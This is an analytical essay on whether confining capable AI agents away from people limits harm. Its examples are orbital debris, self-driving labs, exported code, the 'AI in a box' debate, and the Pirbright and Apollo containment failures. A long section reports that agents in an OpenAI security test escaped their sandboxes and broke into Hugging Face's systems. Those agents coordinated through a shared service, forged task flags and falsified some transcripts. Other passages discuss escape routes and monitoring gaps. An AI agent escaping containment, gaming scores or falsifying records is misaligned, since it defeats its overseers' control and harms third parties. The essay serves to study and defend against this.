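People would still have some of the same reasons to enter a factory run by a capable agent, because pumps leak and sensors get dirty there too. If nobody works there, small faults may build up until a crew has to make a long visit. By then the agent would have run the building alone for months and might have rearranged it, so the crew's drawings could be wrong. Lockout is also less reliable if the agent controls equipment the crew doesn't know about.

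Small chances add up over time, as they do with repeated runs of a leaky sandbox. If each day carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that someone enters a site, the chance of at least one visitor is about 0.7 per cent over a week but 97 per cent over ten years. An owner could reasonably treat the site as empty for a week, but should plan for a visitor over ten years.

Orbit is much better protected than a factory because it is so hard to reach. But if people stay away, failed chips go unrepaired, as in Forethought's model of orbital data centres, and cheaper human spaceflight would make repair visits more tempting. Keeping people away would be even harder if mining and manufacturing moved off Earth for a thousand years, because people would have to avoid some of the most valuable sites in the solar system for all that time. No fence or treaty has kept its original purpose for nearly that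 long.

The ICRC's approach suggests a partial remedy. A commander has to judge a particular area over a particular period, and an agent's owner could do the same. Permission to run the agent unsupervised would then expire after a week or a month unless someone checked the site again. The agent could also stop automatically when a person arrived, as a robot arm does, but it would have to detect people reliably even when a sensor failed or was fooled.

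### Which conditions a capable agent keeps

Fenced robots and human-supervised missile defences share four features that each make it easier to keep people away. They have a fixed reach and a known amount of energy, they stay active only briefly or stop on command, and they cannot plan a way around the barrier.

| | Fenced robot arm | Ship's missile defence | Anti-personnel mine | Capable agent |
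|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reach | Yes | Yes, within weapon range | Yes | Only if every channel is fixed |
| Known energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | For its machinery, not its messages |
| Brief or stoppable | Yes | Yes | Often not | If the operator insists |
| Unable to plan around the barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Mines usually lack only one of the four features. A mine stays where the soldier put it, its explosive charge has a known size, and it cannot plan. But it can stay active for longer than anyone can keep people away, and that was enough to make fencing and monitoring inadequate. So having three of the features may not make up for lacking the fourth.

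An engineer can draw a robot arm's reach on a floor plan, but an AI agent's reach is everything it can affect through its network connections, tools and other channels, and it can grow while the agent works. If the agent finds a forgotten connection or learns to use a new tool, the owner's record of its reach is out of date. The owner can keep that reach fixed only by knowing about every channel and preventing the agent from opening more.

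A robot arm's power and the weight of its load limit how hard it can hit someone, and the size of a mine's charge limits its blast. Engineers can use these figures to calculate a safe distance. This also works for machinery that an agent controls, but the harm an agent can do through information has no comparable limit. A short message persuading a technician to open the wrong valve takes little energy to send, but it can cause as much damage as the valve allows.

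A short duration is the easiest condition to preserve, because an operator can switch an agent off after ten minutes. This works less well if the agent leaves a furnace heating or another program running. Short runs also conflict with the proposal's appeal, since an agent that needs a fresh inspection every ten minutes is hardly unsupervised. A month-long research project or a mine on an asteroid needs far more time.

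**Planning.** A capable agent fails this condition by definition, because it can plan. When the gate switch on a robot cell wears out, the arm does not detect the fault and exploit it. Engineers can therefore treat the failure as random, test the switch regularly and replace it in time. With a capable agent, they also have to ask whether the agent could find or cause the failure.

These losses make the ICRC's demand much harder to meet. An engineer can describe every possible movement of an arm bolted to the floor by giving its reach and maximum speed. Nobody has an equally simple description of what an agent that can write programs and choose its own tools might do in a month.

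Suppose a capable agent plans the welds for a robot arm inside an ordinary cell, and its only output is a stream of movement commands. The gate switch and the mechanical stops work independently of the agent's software, so the arm can reach no further than before and still stops when someone opens the gate. The cell still protects workers from the arm, whatever the agent is trying to do.

That protection lasts only while the agent cannot influence the safety equipment. If it can raise the speed limit, disable the switch or send messages to the person with the key, the builder's assumptions about the cell no longer hold. The 2025 revision's cybersecurity requirements address part of this problem.

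A welding agent can do its job under such tight restrictions because the factory needs only the finished part from it. The same restrictions would keep a research agent from doing its job, since its results have to leave the cell.

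## Effects that leave while the boundary holds

A boundary can work exactly as its designer intended and still let harm through, because useful results have to leave. Even if no agent ever escapes and the boundary never fails, it still seems doubtful that serious harm requires people within reach, because an agent's actions can have effects far from where it acts. Someone who poisons a reservoir, for example, may be miles from the people who drink the water.

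An owner can choose where an agent acts, but where its effects occur depends on what happens to the things that leave the environment, such as how a fragment drifts, who buys a part, or which computer runs a program. This problem takes a different form in each of the four kinds of environment without people.

### Debris from empty orbits

In 2009 two uncrewed satellites, Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, collided 790 kilometres above the Earth. According to *Space Sustainability* (2026), the debris spread to altitudes from 200 to 1,700 kilometres, which is almost all of low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly. The International Space Station, which is crewed, orbits within that range.

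Even small debris is dangerous because of its speed. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculate that two objects on randomly oriented circular orbits meet at four-thirds of their orbital speed on average, or about 10 kilometres per second at an altitude of 550 kilometres. At that speed, a pea-sized fragment weighing one gram has as much energy as a one-tonne car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour.

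A collision can produce thousands of fragments, and any of the larger ones may destroy another satellite and produce thousands more. Drag from the upper atmosphere slowly pulls debris down. If collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them, the debris keeps multiplying even if nobody adds to it. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described this effect, now called the *Kessler syndrome*, in 1978.

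As a simplified example, suppose each collision causes an average of half a further collision before its fragments fall out of orbit. One collision then leads to an average total of two, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each causes 1.1 more, the expected total has no limit. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) finds that random fluctuations alone can start a cascade, so staying below the threshold calculated from averages makes a cascade less likely but doesn't rule it out.

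Surveillance networks were tracking about 47,360 objects in orbit on 2 November 2026, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). About 15,800 satellites were still working. From a statistical model, ESA estimates that there are also 1.5 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimetres across, and 230 million between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre. The UK Space Agency's *How we protected the UK and space in October 2026* (2026) gives a lower count of 35,463 objects in the US catalogue, and reports 1,186 collision risks to UK-licensed satellites in October.

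The debris would keep increasing even if nobody launched another satellite, according to ESA's (2026) overview of its annual debris report. The agency's score for the long-term effect of current behaviour in orbit rose in one year from about 4 times the level it considers acceptable to about 50 times. The jump suggests that the projection is sensitive to assumptions about future launches. Thiele and colleagues note that the early phase of a collision cascade takes decades to centuries, though some researchers think it has already begun.

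Switching the machines off wouldn't solve this. An autonomous weapon can become inert when its battery dies, but a satellite keeps orbiting and can no longer steer. ESA's full report (2026) attributes 96 per cent of the debris risk in low Earth orbit to inactive objects, mostly spent rocket stages.

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites plan their collision-avoidance manoeuvres with no human in the loop, according to *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026). To show how much depends on such manoeuvres, Thiele and colleagues calculated what would happen if every satellite stopped steering. They counted any two satellites passing within 10 metres of each other as a possible collision, though some of those would miss. The expected wait for a possible collision was 5.5 days as of June 2025, compared with 164 days in 2018. Their formula for the chance of at least one within *t* days, 1 − e^(−t/5.5), gives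 about 17 per cent for the first day.

The suggested causes include a solar storm and a catastrophic software fault. An agent in sole charge of a large constellation could cause the same result by mistake. SpaceX has applied to operate a million data-centre satellites, more than 60 times the number of satellites working today. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) adds that data centres a kilometre or more across would be difficult to steer out of the way of debris.

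The harm to people on the ground would be mostly indirect, such as a late storm warning or a lost connection, and it is hard to say how many people would die as a result. Debris can also harm people directly, because pieces of objects that re-enter the atmosphere can reach the ground. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered in 2025, although ESA describes the risk to any one person as extremely low. Debris is therefore a clear counterexample to the premise that confining agents to places without people limits the harm they can do, but it is weak evidence that an accident in orbit would be a catastrophe on Earth.

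### A laboratory that exports recipes

A *self-driving laboratory* combines automated equipment with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The software selects an experiment and turns it into instructions for the machines, which carry it out. The software then analyses the data and selects the next experiment.

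OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory of this kind to find a cheaper way of making proteins with the working parts of cells instead of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes six cycles in which the model designed batches of experiments and the laboratory ran them and returned the results. Ginkgo Bioworks puts the total at more than 36,000 experiments. The test protein glows green, so success was quick to measure.

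*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost per gram 40 per cent below the previous best, and 27 per cent more protein per litre. The laboratory can run without constant human oversight, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that the AI system did not produce all of the gains.

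Ginkgo now sells the improved reaction mix, which shows how a result can reach people who never go near the laboratory. Nothing suggests that the mix is dangerous.

Safety checks in such laboratories mostly cover what happens inside the laboratory. In the Ginkgo project, software checked that each experiment was properly specified. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a stricter system that rejects any plan that would overfill a container, make moving parts collide, shake a sample too fast or combine chemicals that react dangerously. A plan to make a slow-acting poison could pass all of these checks.

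*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that knowledge gained for gene therapy might also help someone engineer a pathogen. It suggests that if a model predicts that a requested product would be too toxic to humans, a program should automatically halt the request and call in human reviewers. This check on the product works only if the prediction is accurate. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse is concentrated where capable agents are combined with laboratories that customers can operate remotely, because the automation that helps legitimate researchers also helps non-experts run sophisticated experiments.

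Data can do harm without anyone misusing it. Suppose a robotic laboratory with no people in it measures how fast the body clears a new drug, and a badly calibrated instrument doubles every figure. Researchers who calculate a daily dose from those figures will recommend twice the right amount for patients in hospitals.

### Faulty goods and merged code

An automated factory can export a flaw in the same way. An agent running a brake-hose factory might shorten the curing time of the rubber to save energy. The hoses would pass the pressure test at the end of the line, then crack after two winters on the road. At 2,000 hoses a day, the factory would ship 60,000 in a month. An explosion in the building could injure only the people in or near it, but the danger from the flawed hoses grows with the number sold, and a single brake failure can hurt several people.

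Software can leave a sandbox with even less effort. An agent writing code in a sandbox may have no passwords and no network access. But once an organisation *merges* that code, adding it to the version of a program that it maintains and eventually runs, the code will run with whatever access the live system gives it, even if the agent has long since stopped.

Krentsel and colleagues described a database program that passed its tests without storing the data. It did no harm in testing, but a hospital that installed it would have lost its patients' records. The sandbox would still have worked as intended, because only the code that the owner had asked for left it.

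Harm of this kind can be transmitted or delayed, but in neither case does the agent have to cross the boundary or meet anyone.

### The price of letting nothing out

An owner could prevent all of these harms by letting nothing leave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss this option in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete, with no one ever allowed near them, and call it "safe, but useless".

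An environment for a capable agent is worth paying for only if it exports something, such as the answers an orbital data centre sends to Earth. But anything it exports is also a channel through which the agent can affect people outside.

The forum post *AI that doesn't want to get out* proposes a compromise. The AI has a week and 10,000 cubic metres of space to invent a cure for AIDS, and only evenly released waste heat and a written answer in a book may leave. One commenter objected that no machine can avoid having other effects, because every object with mass exerts gravity on every other. That is true but hardly matters in practice. A more serious complaint was that the AI, though probably safe, wouldn't cure AIDS.

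### Alice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a very narrow channel defeats the purpose of confinement. Suppose the AI can talk to only one person, Alice, and her employers hope to obtain extraordinary new technology through her. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI is valuable because it can invent things that no person could.
2. To build such an invention, Alice has to do many things that she doesn't fully understand.
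3. The AI's instructions, not Alice's intentions, then determine what those actions achieve.
4. Alice has become the AI's arms and legs, so the AI can act in the world after all.

For example, the AI might give Alice a 400-step recipe for a drug. Step 212 is to keep a mixture at 61 degrees for nine hours. She can't tell whether this makes the drug work or produces a contaminant, but she has to do it to make the drug.

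The Alice argument would work even if nobody could persuade Alice to break a rule, because she does the damage by doing her job. It doesn't require a hostile AI either, since an honest mistake in step 212 would have the same effect. People often mistake it for an argument about persuasion, which is a separate risk. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could probably talk its way out. He once won a $20 bet, staking nothing himself, by playing the AI in a private chat and persuading the other person to release him.

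The argument is strongest for inventions far beyond human understanding. *If Anyone Builds It* compares checking such an invention to examining a machine built by an advanced alien race with a powerful incentive to trick us. The argument is weaker for the work agents do now, because a biochemist can read a recipe made of familiar ingredients and question any unusual ones.

Another flaw in the argument is that Alice can sometimes check what she doesn't understand. For example, she can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct without knowing how anyone solved it. So the central question is how much of what people want from capable agents can be checked this way, and how much is like the 400-step recipe.

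Yudkowsky and Soares also object that developers won't confine their systems. An AI with access to email and the web earns more money, and a company that withheld this access could lose to a more reckless one. This is a reason to doubt that companies would adopt the proposal, but not a reason to doubt that it would work if they did.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The most promising reply to the Alice argument is to export only things that are easier for people to check than for the agent to make. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some effort, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, by multiplying.

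A machine-checked proof takes this idea much further. If the proof checker is sound, it will reject a false step even if the proof is a million lines long, Alice can't follow it, and the agent is trying to deceive her.

This works for proofs, for solutions to many puzzles and scheduling problems, and for software whose owner can state exactly what it must do, since formal verification can then check it. It doesn't work for most things that have to function in a body, a market or a forest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, biology depends on laboratory experiments, whereas computation alone can verify ideas in mathematics and physics. This is right about biology, but a theory in physics still has to agree with measurements.

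An agent might design a new bacterium to digest plastic in landfill sites. No program can predict from its genome everything it will do in soil, rivers and people's lungs. A proof can be checked because there is an exact statement to check and a complete set of rules to check it against, but nobody can supply either for the bacterium.

A correct proof can still be harmful, because a checker confirms only that the theorem is true and doesn't test whether it is safe to publish. If the theorem showed that a procedure quickly factors enormous numbers, criminals could use that procedure to break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers. Someone also has to read the theorem's statement to make sure it means what the owner thinks it means.

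### Letting less out

An owner can also limit how much information leaves, for instance to the one bit in a yes-or-no answer. But the limit has to cover the whole series of answers, because 20 of them can pick out one possibility from more than a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

Even a short answer can have large consequences. If an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe to open, a wrong "yes" could kill everyone on it. Limiting how much information an answer can contain protects the owner from unwanted extras, but not from the consequences of acting on the answer.

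The limit and the check work well together for proofs. The checker can read the million-line proof inside the boundary and release only its verdict, so the owner learns that the theorem is true without receiving anything else the agent wrote. The bacterium can't be reduced to a short output like this, because a landfill operator needs the organism itself or its complete genome.

The forum post's book can also hold more than it seems. The author would ban computer code and anything else "Turing-complete", meaning able to express any computation. But a 300-page book with 2,000 characters per page holds 600,000 characters. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has an unusually small genome, about 580,000 letters long, which would fit. The genome isn't computer code, so the ban wouldn't cover it, but a well-equipped laboratory could make DNA from the printed sequence.

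Limits on physical quantity have a similar gap. They work for a solvent or an explosive, because a gram can do only so much damage, but living things can multiply. A single bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if its food never ran out.

### Waiting and testing

The pause Drexler wanted between design and release is useful if people spend it looking for faults, or if the faults appear on their own in that time. The brake-hose company would have seen the cracks if it had tested some hoses on cars for two winters. Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, which catches errors that appear quickly but misses code written to malfunction on a later date.

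Waiting adds nothing once a sound checker has passed a proof. It also reveals almost nothing about a bacterium in a freezer, because the bacterium does nothing there. Growing it in a sealed greenhouse for a year would reveal more, but only about its behavior in greenhouses over that year. A collision cascade in orbit can take decades or centuries to develop, which is longer than any operator could wait. Waiting also delays income, and Ginkgo was already selling its reaction mix when it announced the result.

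Independent testing means that someone other than the agent examines the product. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that an AI scientist pursuing efficiency might skip safety tests on cells and go straight to animal tests, a shortcut that an outside tester has no reason to take.

Testing suits goods that are made in large numbers and fail in ways that testers can recognise. If 300 randomly chosen hoses all pass a test that reveals the fault, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are faulty. But if 1 in 10,000 is faulty, testing 300 will miss the fault 97 per cent of the time, and a month's production will contain about six faulty hoses.

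These calculations assume that the product wasn't designed to fool the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution mainly during them. A capable agent that knew how testers would examine its product might do something similar, so testers would need to vary their methods and keep some secret.

Outside testers would also have to keep up with the supply of new materials. The Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper article *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes a self-driving laboratory that carried out 120 experiments on light-emitting materials in 12 hours. It also reports that algorithms can suggest new recipes faster than laboratories can test them. At that rate, if one experiment in 100 produced something worth exporting, outside testers would receive about 17 new materials a week.

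The bacterium is again the hardest case. It multiplies and mutates after release, so the testers will have examined only its ancestors. To learn what it does to soil or animals, they have to expose soil or animals to it, which creates a small version of the risk the sealed laboratory was supposed to remove.

If an owner exports only the verdicts of a proof checker, people can approve the checker once and then leave the agent alone, which is close to what the proposal promises. Exporting new organisms requires people to examine each one before it leaves, perhaps for years, even if nobody works inside the laboratory.

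## Whether the boundary holds against the agent inside it

Checking an agent's output protects people only if nothing leaves by a route the owner isn't watching. Boundaries have failed even with nothing intelligent inside them, and those failures help show what risk a capable agent adds.

### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth, a highly infectious livestock disease. Scientists did not believe this strain was circulating in nature, but laboratories a few kilometres away at Pirbright were using it. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reports that the Institute for Animal Health had small amounts for experiments, while the vaccine company Merial was growing 12,000 litres.

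The boundary was meant to keep the virus away from farm animals. The laboratories kept air pressure lower inside than outside, filtered outgoing air, and required staff to change their clothes and shower on the way out. Investigators found no defects in the laboratories' major safety features, but the virus most likely left through the drains.

Merial disinfected its liquid waste with chemicals, but the quantities were so large that this probably didn't kill all the virus. The waste then flowed through underground pipes to a second treatment plant. Government inspectors knew the pipes might carry live virus, so they counted them as part of the site's containment.

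*Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a news release from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. The most likely explanation is that contaminated water leaked into the soil, perhaps helped by heavy rain in July, and that construction vehicles then picked up some of the soil and drove past the first infected farm. Spratt stresses that nobody has confirmed this by experiment.

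The government banned livestock movements nationwide, and exports of British meat and livestock stopped. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that officials declared the outbreak over on 8 September and confirmed another case four days later. The disease reached only eight premises, all in Surrey and Berkshire, but the last European export restrictions stayed in place until 31 December. Sheep farmers in Scotland and Wales suffered serious financial hardship because they couldn't move their animals during the usual selling season.

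People had worried about the old pipes for several years, but the institute, Merial and the government department responsible had not found the money to replace them. Merial's site director thought the waste probably contained live virus, but the institute's safety officer apparently didn't know this. Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* reports that Anderson called the outbreak "an avoidable event". In November a faulty valve at Merial released the virus into the drains again, but the repaired drains contained it.

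### Quarantine after the Moon landing

In the 1960s a few scientists feared that astronauts would bring back lunar microbes that could devastate life on Earth. Most of their colleagues thought this very unlikely, but nobody could rule it out. NASA therefore aimed to contain the crew, the lunar samples and everything else exposed to the Moon until it could release them safely.

*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes how plans for a receiving laboratory grew in about four months from a 100-square-foot room to a $9 million building. Adding biological containment raised the estimate to more than $23 million. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (Degroot, 2023) puts the cost of the whole quarantine at over $100 million.

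The weak point in the Apollo quarantine was the landing at sea. A senior public health official warned that microbes could escape into the ocean when the capsule vented air and someone opened the hatch. NASA's engineers replied that lifting an unopened capsule onto a ship would endanger the crew. An astronaut had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, the chairman of the committee on back contamination later wrote to the head of NASA that a leak during recovery would make the rest of the expensive quarantine useless.

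When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, its capsule vented during descent and was still opened at sea, according to IFLScience. The quarantine laboratory also leaked. In August, *Time* reported ten contamination alarms in less than three weeks. Most were false, but one leak exposed four technicians to lunar dust, and they had to join the astronauts in quarantine. The *Deccan Herald*, drawing on Degroot's research, reports that 24 workers were exposed and that NASA largely hid the failures from the public.

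This caused no harm, because the samples contained no dangerous organisms. Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, the agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

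Each agent worked in its own sandbox. OpenAI's technical report says this isolation was meant to guard against unauthorised outside connections, use of prohibited sites, and network activity that staff couldn't see or trace. The agents were also supposed to be unable to communicate with one another. But they all had access to the same internal service, which they needed to install software, and that service had its own internet connection. They used it to exchange messages and, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to get online.

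OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

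Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The attack did not improve their scores.

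The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and limited internal data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They broke into an application on another company's platform and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research system. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The known damage was to companies and their computers, so the incident is much stronger evidence that boundaries fail than that these failures injure people.

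OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but they decided not to stop it. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarms led to a wider investigation only on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed passwords and heard that they had already been cancelled.

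The outside evidence is limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the researchers' report, although they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers examined.

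### A bad sandbox, or a limit on sandboxes

Some people blame the engineering. One commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog wrote that a secure sandbox would have held, and that "Airgapping is a thing", meaning that a computer can be completely disconnected from outside networks. Another complained that OpenAI had left a live internet cable within reach of a machine built for hacking.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to the test. The company calculates that the software's current version would have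 alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that the failure lay as much in the agents' alignment as in the sandbox's security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The best evidence for this view is that agents got out again after the first repair. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet by a different route. The repaired drains at Pirbright held because a virus, unlike these agents, doesn't look for another way out.

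The repair also came too late to undo what the agents had learned. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the model's attempts to probe the systems around it, which may have made it more likely to probe them again. An unnoticed leak during training can therefore make an agent better at finding other leaks.

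The agents surely attacked their sandbox partly because their job was to attack software. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer in the same test, though an owner who also ran 100 times as many agents would lose most of the benefit. But the trouble began with much more ordinary work. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open, and it tried to break through to the internet to get them.

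In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier compares AI systems to genies that grant wishes in unwanted ways, and argues that nobody can state a goal precisely enough to prevent this. He also argues that cheaper, freely available models could have carried out the same attack. He therefore thinks that export restrictions, compulsory kill switches, a pause in research and other attempts at control are futile, and that governments should instead make sure defenders have the best AI. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused to help.

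In July, the company under attack disclosed the intrusion before the company responsible knew about it, which gives Schneier some support. But his argument is mainly about people who won't accept restrictions. An export ban is useless against someone who already has the model, but that isn't evidence about whether an owner who wants to confine an agent can do so. His list of futile measures doesn't include sandboxes or disconnection. Someone could consistently expect careful owners to succeed and still prepare for attacks from everyone else's agents.

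In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, Harvard computer scientist James Mickens describes his group's work on hardware and software that would make it harder for AI models to escape. He thinks that AI companies cannot guarantee how their models will behave in every situation, and that regulators need a way to check that companies use the protections available.

OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in, because it had several chances to stop the test and could have cut the connection. But a boundary that depends on someone noticing and closing each new hole is a poor basis for leaving agents unsupervised. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the case with other companies' tests that were connected to real organisations by mistake, and argues that operators must keep verifying a boundary while the agent runs. This would help, but operators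 would have to supervise the boundary continuously, even if they didn't supervise the agent.

### What a theorem says about containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that containment also has a mathematical limit. They consider a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person, and argue that no general procedure could examine every program and decide whether running it would harm people.

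The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. The answer is sometimes obvious but can be extremely hard to find. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it stops, we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a problem from 1742 that mathematicians failed to solve for centuries. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and input.

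The proof about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always tells us correctly, in a finite time, whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Assume that running T is harmless in itself, because T only calculates and has no contact with the world.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam above a town.
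4. The new program harms people if T stops, and never reaches the harmful step if T runs for ever.
5. Ask Harm about the new program. If it answers "harmful", T stops. If it answers "harmless", T never stops.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

If T searches the even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the town was safe. The theorem is about whether harm ever happens, however late. Even if the answer was "harmful", the town might stay safe for longer than the age of the universe, because T might take that long to find a counterexample.

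Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. No procedure can always tell the two cases apart, so they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. As the paper explains, the halting problem rules out a method that can predict what every program will do, but we can still predict what some programs will do. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to check, and engineers have verified safety-critical software such as train scheduling systems. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such checks work only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would have to handle almost any problem and take in information about the whole world.

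A cautious checker can also avoid the problem by approving only programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, perhaps including the one that searches the even numbers, but it need never approve a harmful one. The theorem rules out a checker that never makes either mistake. An owner who mainly wants to prevent disasters would much rather reject a useful program than approve a harmful one.

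Turing's proof also concerns imaginary machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with a fixed memory and no new input has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. The strict impossibility therefore doesn't apply to real computers, since someone could in principle find out which happens by waiting. But waiting is hopeless in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

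The proof's most important limitation for confinement is that a boundary can work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. The harmful step in the proof works only if the program can open the dam. If nothing connects the computer to the dam or anything else outside, the owner can leave the program running without knowing whether it will ever reach that step. The proofs in *Containment Verification* also rely on this.

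The difficulty returns when the owner wants to use what the agent produces. Someone then has to decide whether a program or a plan is safe to release, and no method can do this correctly in every case. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on perfect inspection of the agent's output than against confining the agent.

### Disconnection and distance

The software that enforces a sandbox's rules has flaws, and a more capable agent is likely to find more of them. Removing a network cable leaves no flaw to exploit in that connection, so physical disconnection is more likely than software rules to withstand agents that keep improving.

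Fully disconnecting the agents from the internet would almost certainly have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face. But if OpenAI had disconnected a whole data centre and left the agents on a shared internal network, they could still have exchanged messages and tampered with OpenAI's own systems. To prevent that, the company would have had to separate the agents from one another, for example by giving each one a fixed copy of the software it needed instead of a shared service.

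Disconnecting a computer from networks removes the routes out where technical skill helps an agent most, but people still have to carry data in and results out, and those routes depend on human judgement. A more capable agent may be better at hiding something in a file or at persuading the person who carries it.

The equipment the agent controls also matters. An agent that can only print text on a screen cannot replace a missing cable. In an automated factory, an agent with robot arms and a stock of electronic parts might be able to build a radio transmitter. The operators would then have to control the materials as well as the network, or shield the whole factory to block radio signals. Physical boundaries also need maintenance, as the drains at Pirbright did, and an agent in charge of maintenance would be responsible for the boundary that confines it.

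The main drawback of disconnecting an agent is that it becomes less useful. Some of OpenAI's training and testing needed web pages or new software, and its technical report describes the original controls as a balance between security and utility. A coding agent without a connection can't look up a newly reported bug, and someone has to deliver every update by hand. Monitoring the agent remotely also requires some connection, although hardware that only carries data outwards can reduce the danger.

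OpenAI reports that tighter isolation, even without complete disconnection, caused "significant cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It paused some training to strengthen and test its defences, moved staff to security and alignment work, and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its account in August.

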